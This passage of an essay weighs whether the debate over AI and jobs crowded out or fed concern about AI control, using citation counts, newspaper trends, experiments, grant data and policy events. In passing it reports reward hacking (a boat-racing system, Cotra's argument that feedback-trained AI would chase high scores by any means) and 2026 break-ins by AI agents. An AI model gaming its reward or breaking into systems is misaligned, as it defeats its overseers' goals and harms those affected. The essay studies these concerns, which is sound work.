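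The long-term half has no section on economics. It cites only one paper from an economics journal, a game theory paper that helps with the question of how one machine should reason about another. It doesn't discuss wages, which is strange because machines that surpass people at most mental tasks would threaten wages far more than the automation in the short-term half. The passages on unemployment and control both cite the same book on the singularity, by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan.

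### Methods from economics, and a law that came back

Amodei and colleagues cite three works on jobs: *The Second Machine Age*, Frey and Osborne's study, and the OECD study that criticized it. They mention these briefly as examples of other questions that deserve research, and say they "strongly support" work on economics. Neither of the two AI papers cites Autor or Acemoglu and Restrepo on tasks. This may be partly because some of that work was very new.

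"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives more attention to economists' statistical methods. One of its five problems is that a system trained in one setting may fail in another, as when a speech recognizer trained on clear recordings meets background noise and unfamiliar accents. Most machine learning systems are reliable only if the new data resemble the training data in every respect. Econometricians have long worked with weaker assumptions. For example, an economist studying how schooling affects pay can't measure everything else that affects pay. But if living near a college makes people more likely to attend and has no other effect on their pay, the economist can use distance from a college to isolate the effect of schooling. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a similar approach could make AI systems reliable when only a few specified features of the world stay the same. They thought it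 promising but undeveloped in machine learning, because econometricians had done most of the work on it. Six of the paper's 11 crossing references are in this passage.

Their list also includes a work by Charles Goodhart, a British economist who studied monetary policy. Goodhart's law holds that a statistic stops being a good guide once people try to control it. OpenAI's boat-racing system is an example. Russell and colleagues had mentioned the law a year earlier but cited Bostrom instead of Goodhart. In 2026 the economists Growiec and Prettner gave it as one of six reasons alignment is hard, and cited a paper from MIRI, an AI risk organization.

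Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of an "extreme" scenario and argue that people can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios. Some economists treated the book in much the same way, citing it and moving on, so their response did not reflect a prejudice peculiar to their field.

### Whether economists crossed over more after 2023

The economists' shares rise steadily, from 2 percent in 2015 to about 40 percent in 2026, but much of the increase comes from the choice of subject. Autor was writing about employment, and the two latest papers are about extinction. Charles Jones offers a slightly better comparison, because he co-wrote the 2017 paper on growth and wrote the 2023 one alone. He and his coauthors cited Yudkowsky in 2017 on the mathematics of self-improvement, and in 2023 Jones cited an earlier work by Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk.

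Unlike the earlier economists, Growiec and Prettner use ideas from the literature to justify the events in their model. They explain the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, the danger that training will produce aims the designers did not choose, and the lack of a second chance. They cite four posts from LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. In one, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy argues that AI trained on human feedback would learn to get high scores by any available means.

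That paper isn't typical of recent economics. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan 2026) surveys research on the economics of AI and lists catastrophic risk last among its topics, after growth, jobs, public finance and several others. Its passage on weighing growth against catastrophe cites Jones and then Acemoglu and Lensman, all economists. Economists now take extinction seriously enough to include it in a survey of the field, but a reader who followed those two references would start with economists' models of the danger instead of the original arguments for it.

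There is less evidence about citations in the other direction after 2016. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of alignment research, cites a paper that the economist Korinek co-wrote with AI policy researchers. The paper is about regulating the most capable models, which is not really economics.

### Larger studies

Fourcade, Ollion and Algan report that in 1997 about 81 percent of citations in economics were to other work in economics, compared with 59 percent in political science and 52 percent in sociology, so a reference list with a tenth of its entries on the singularity is unusual. But the 2017 papers come from a conference on AI, and economists with no interest in superintelligence had no reason to cite work on it.

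*Mind the Gap!* (2025), the largest study of divisions within AI research, does not cover economists. It examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning and language processing. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and about 5 percent of the papers provided over 85 percent of the links between the two groups. If safety researchers rarely work even with other AI researchers who study harm, their distance from labor economists seems less likely to reflect a particular hostility between those two fields.

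A few people also seem to connect economics and AI risk. Jones thanks Korinek and Philip Trammell, who wrote a survey of growth under transformative AI together, and Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth. Growiec and Prettner also thank Korinek and Trammell. The sample of seven papers is far too small to measure how much the exchange between the two fields depends on these few people.

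### What the counts miss

Even the totals are less reliable than they look. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the 2016 paper as a survey of 170 papers, but the 170 entries include books, open letters and a recording of someone exploiting a bug in Super Mario World. Amodei and colleagues also cite a chapter on networks from a handbook of economic sociology as a source for a statistical method. That citation is almost certainly a mistake, and the count of 11 leaves it out, but software that counts citations would include it as a citation of sociology.

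Aghion and colleagues take their definition of AI as an agent that achieves goals from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg co-founded DeepMind and spoke on the intelligence explosion panel in Puerto Rico. The economists name both men in a footnote but left them out of the reference list, so a count based on the list also misses where they come closest to the idea of AI as an agent.

Forum posts are also easy to lose. Amodei and colleagues cite a 2012 LessWrong post for its informal discussion of "low impact" machines, but their reference gives only the author, title and year. They also say that two of their own blogs inspired parts of the paper. Leaving out such sources makes AI safety research look less connected to earlier work than it was.

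The most important borrowings may have no citation. Russell and colleagues write that AI's standard of intelligence is related to "economic notions of rationality" but cite no economist. Amodei and colleagues write that the real purpose of avoiding side effects is to avoid negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on people who had no part in a decision. They don't give a source either, presumably because they thought every reader would know the term.

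## Whether the automation debate crowded out concern about control or prepared the way for it

Economists and AI risk researchers met now and then and sometimes cited each other, but we can't tell from that whether the argument about jobs drew attention away from the argument about control or led people to it. Both concerns may also have grown independently, because people worried more about everything machines might do as the machines improved.

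| | Jobs crowded out control | Jobs prepared the ground | Both followed progress in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and public | When coverage of jobs surges, control gets less than it otherwise would | People who fear for their jobs go on to fear loss of control | Both fears rise after an advance in AI |
| Research money | Funders choose jobs over control | Funders of research on jobs go on to pay for research on control | Both budgets grow separately |
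| Careers and institutions | People who might have studied control study jobs instead | People and institutions move from jobs to control | People take up control after seeing what new systems can do |
| Government | Officials deal with jobs and put off control | Officials who worked on jobs take on control | Governments act on both after a breakthrough |

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

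In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) separately measured fears about jobs and fears of losing control of AI in the *New York Times* from January 1986 to mid-2016. Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, had co-chaired the 2009 panel of AI researchers that was skeptical of an intelligence explosion. He and Fast extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than 3 million articles. They paid three people to read each paragraph and mark the hopes and fears in it, and counted a fear if at least one of them marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

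In the last years of the series, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. The share that expressed worry about jobs had also risen sharply, while fewer articles expressed hope that AI would make work easier or unnecessary. Coverage of AI had also grown steeply since late 2009. If a newspaper triples its coverage of AI and the share that mentions loss of control also triples, it publishes nine times as many articles that mention loss of control.

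Fear for jobs therefore did not drive loss of control out of the *Times*, but it could have slowed the growth in coverage of control. For example, an advance in AI might lead editors to run 50 more articles about jobs and, if space were unlimited, ten more about control. If every ten articles about jobs displaced one about control, the editors would run only five more about control. Coverage of both subjects would still rise, but control would get half the additional articles it would have had.

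The modern jobs debate probably did not introduce *Times* readers to the problem of control. In 2009, two years before Brynjolfsson and McAfee published *Race Against the Machine*, the newspaper reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. But fear for jobs was older, and in a separate search of article summaries, Fast and Horvitz found the first worry about AI and jobs in the early 1980s. Their main series contains 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, which is too few to show which fear changed first from one month to the next.

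The growth in AI coverage after 2009 followed a revival of neural networks, which fits the third reading, although Fast and Horvitz were not sure of the cause. Publicity efforts by some of the people covered also played a part. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), more than 1,000 articles that year featured the institute or its members.

Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to recognize fear of losing control in Reddit posts, and found a similar rise between 2010 and 2015. They did not run the same test for fear of losing jobs. The opinion polls they cite, from 2015 and 2016, were too recent to show a trend.

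### What headlines do to people's worries

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than newspaper counts can. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Between February and June 2024, participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

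Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen:

| What people rated about present harms | Scale | Study | Effect of existential risk headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests |
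|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| Impact | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative, and it did not reappear in the third and largest study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for chance alone to produce three or four apparently significant results at the usual threshold, so they were right to correct for it. Participants also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. Job losses, bias and misinformation were among their main worries.

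This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget about jobs. But the crowding-out hypothesis is that attention to jobs reduces concern about control, which could be true even if the reverse isn't. People still need to earn a living after reading about extinction, but those who expect to lose their jobs this year may have little patience for a danger that could be decades away.

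The experiments provide part of the missing test. One group read only headlines about present harms, and in the third study that group also rated existential risks. The article doesn't estimate how those headlines changed the ratings, but Hoes and Gilardi published their data, so another researcher could. That estimate would still combine the effects of headlines about jobs and headlines about other harms. Rating scales are also a weak test of competition between concerns, because respondents can rate every danger highly without having to choose among them, as an editor must for a front page.

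The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* borrows the economists' terms and cites the study as proof that existential risk does not distract from immediate harms. It advises readers to assume that claims of distraction are generally false. This advice goes too far, because a survey of individuals can't show what happens inside a foundation or a ministry. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful, counting the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

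Other research gives some support to the view that the automation debate prepared the way for concern about control. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the warnings to their own lives. The paper, which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as disruption to their work, relationships or mental health. If this is right, talking about jobs is a good way to get people worried about AI. But someone who worries about AI because of their job may want retraining or a tax on robots, and never think about whether anyone can switch the machines off.

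### Two percent of the grants

A good place to check whether research on jobs took money from research on control is the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant program, which funded both. Applicants asked for $105 million, and the 37 grants on the institute's list add up to about $6.7 million. Two grants, totaling about 2 percent of the money awarded, were mainly about work. Michael Webb of Stanford received $76,318, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, received $69,000 for a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a research center on AI policy.

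According to the grant summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, Webb's project began from a conflict in tax policy. Taxes tend to discourage the human effort that technological progress depends on, but people without work may need more tax money as machines run more of the economy. Webb wanted to find out how best to set taxes and subsidies during the transition to a fully automated economy. Vardi hoped that technologists, economists and sociologists could put the subject on the national agenda in a less alarmist way than the press had.

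Two more grants, of $200,000 each, funded work that used economics for other purposes. One was for research on whether AI traders could destabilize financial markets. The other was for applying mechanism design to large numbers of interacting AIs. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce a good result. Including both grants raises the share for economics to about 8 percent, but the mechanism design work is closer to the problem of control than to jobs.

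Research on control could therefore have lost little money to these two projects. The institute turned down about $98 million in requests, and giving Webb's and Vardi's money to alignment instead would have covered about 0.15 percent of that amount. Open Philanthropy, whose staff ranked unemployment below loss of control, added about eight times as much to the program as the two projects received.

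The grants also don't show that the jobs debate brought in money for research on control. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk explained his donation by citing the leading AI researchers who had signed the institute's open letter on safety. People who worried about control evidently feared distraction too, but from films rather than economists. In the same announcement, issued the week a new *Terminator* film opened, Max Tegmark said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

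If anything, concern about control helped research on jobs. Donors who feared for humanity's future paid for Webb's and Vardi's projects. The Future of Life Institute also credits its open letter with inspiring Brynjolfsson, a member of its scientific advisory board, to organize a letter on the digital economy later in 2015. In that letter, more than 1,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, warned that technology could worsen inequality. The institute had an interest in taking the credit, but the order of the two letters supports its account.

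One recipient treated job loss and loss of control as a single problem. AI Impacts, a project at MIRI that tried to forecast human-level AI, received $49,310. According to its summary, such AI might end people's control over what happens and "very likely means they are no longer employable".

Funding for work on AI control grew quickly during the jobs debate. MIRI raised about $1.2 million in 2014, and by 2020 the world was spending around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Spending might have grown faster without the attention to jobs, but nobody has identified a large donor who chose to fund work on jobs instead of control.

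### How people came to the subject

Anton Korinek is the clearest example of an economist who came to worry about controlling AI through work on jobs. Korinek's 2017 paper with Stiglitz began by discussing wages and ended by discussing machines that nobody can own. Korinek then wrote about regulating the most capable models and helped organize the 2025 workshop on transformative AI.

Other economists took different routes. Jones and Growiec came from growth theory. Acemoglu became more worried about superintelligence after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, and Noah Smith did after language models learned to write and run software. Acemoglu and Smith fit the third reading better than either hypothesis, because new behavior by machines changed their minds.

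Economists say their colleagues avoid the question of control for reasons such as cautious journal editors and the assumption that AI will remain a tool. Those reasons would apply even if nobody had studied automation. But an economist who wanted to write about AI and feared rejection may well have chosen robots and wages as the safer topic. That would be crowding out, but it couldn't be measured, because there is no record of the papers economists decided not to write.

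The jobs debate of the 2010s can't have created the first institutions for research on control, since MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute are older. The AI Now Institute did grow out of discussions of jobs and other social effects, beginning with the White House workshop in New York in 2016. In 2023, the institute joined a protest against a government that its members thought was paying too much attention to loss of control.

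### The unions' complaint in 2023

Cantwell-Corn (2023) presented the protesters' side in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak had received a letter from more than 100 organizations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO. They complained that the summit was a "closed door event" that concentrated on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Kate Bell of the TUC objected that working people had "yet to be given a seat at the table".

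This reverses the crowding-out charge, since workers are now the people said to be left out. The letter's example, "being fired from your job by algorithm", concerns how managers use software today, whereas labor economists had been studying how many jobs will be left. The signatories also argued that work on present harms could prepare the way for later work, writing that it would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

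The British government had explained in advance that it did not mean to play down other dangers, including mass automation, but thought existing international talks and national governments were better placed to deal with them. This is a reasonable way to divide the work between meetings, but it did little to reassure unions that had no place at this one.

More time for one subject at a two-day summit means less for another, but governments and foundations can more easily address several at once. If talk of extinction crowded out other causes in 2023, it did not do so everywhere. On the day the protesters published their letter, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and directed the Labor Department to study help for displaced workers. Two days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million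 for work that largely addressed AI's present harms.

In 2016 the White House had shown the opposite imbalance, writing a full report on jobs and setting superintelligence aside. Crowding out would predict that result, but officials said they did so because fears about superintelligence made little difference to near-term policy. The main change between 2016 and the summit was in the technology. The summit took place within a year of ChatGPT's release, which fits the third reading, although scientists' warnings of extinction in the spring of 2023 also mattered.

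### "We must act now"

On 13 July 2026, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, released a statement on AI and the economy. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg published a few hours earlier, reports 15 laureates. Some signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

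The four-sentence statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It gives large-scale job displacement as an example of a risk and much higher living standards as an example of an opportunity. It ends by calling for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI toward complementing people and benefiting society.

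None of the four mentions loss of control or extinction. "Guardrails" could include safety rules, and the third sentence leaves room for risks it doesn't name. But a call to steer AI assumes that people will be able to, which risk researchers doubt.

The omission is weak evidence of what the signatories believed. A short statement has to suit everyone who signs it, and some of these economists would probably have refused to sign a warning about rogue machines. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about loss of control, signed despite the omission. In a separate comment, he asked for "collective, democratic choices" and warned that market forces might leave most citizens behind. He evidently did not think a statement about jobs would harm efforts to prevent loss of control.

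The first sentence may matter more than the omission. Every dismissal of loss of control in the earlier sample of articles relied at least partly on the claim that such machines were far off. The more than 200 economists and AI researchers who signed now said that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years, so they could no longer dismiss the danger as distant so easily. But they didn't need the jobs debate to reach that view. The systems they were using had improved enormously since 2016, and Open Philanthropy had used the comparison with the Industrial Revolution to define transformative AI ten years earlier.

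### How to tell the three apart

Researchers could run a better test by tracking newspaper coverage after events that drew attention to jobs without any advance in AI, such as the publication of Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate in 2013. If articles about control became scarcer in the following weeks, that would suggest crowding out. If they became more common, especially in newspapers that had covered the estimate heavily, that would suggest preparing the way. No change would support the third reading, in which case coverage of both subjects should also have jumped after a technical success such as AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The test would need weekly counts from many newspapers, because the *Times* alone printed too little about control.

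A new experiment could show some people headlines only about lost jobs and others unrelated news, then ask everyone to divide $100 between helping displaced workers, keeping AI under control and causes unrelated to AI. The fixed sum would make people choose between causes, which rating scales don't. If the job headlines led people to give more to workers and the money came mainly from control, concern about jobs would be crowding out concern about control. If it came mainly from the unrelated causes, the two concerns would not be competing much. The researchers would have to ask again some months later, because concern about jobs may take time to lead to concern about control.

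For the 2015 grants, the most useful evidence would be the reviewers' scores for the applications that failed. If Webb's and Vardi's proposals scored lower than alignment proposals that the institute turned down, then someone chose to fund research on jobs with money that could have gone to research on control. If their proposals scored well above the cutoff, they won their grants on merit.

Career histories could settle more than Korinek's example does. Researchers could ask several hundred people who now work on control what first interested them in it, and check the answers against what they had published by then. They could also ask economists whether they had ever abandoned a project on superintelligence, and what they worked on instead. For government, officials' drafts and emails from 2016 would help most, because they might show whether officials cut superintelligence from the agenda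 to make room for jobs or would have set it aside anyway.
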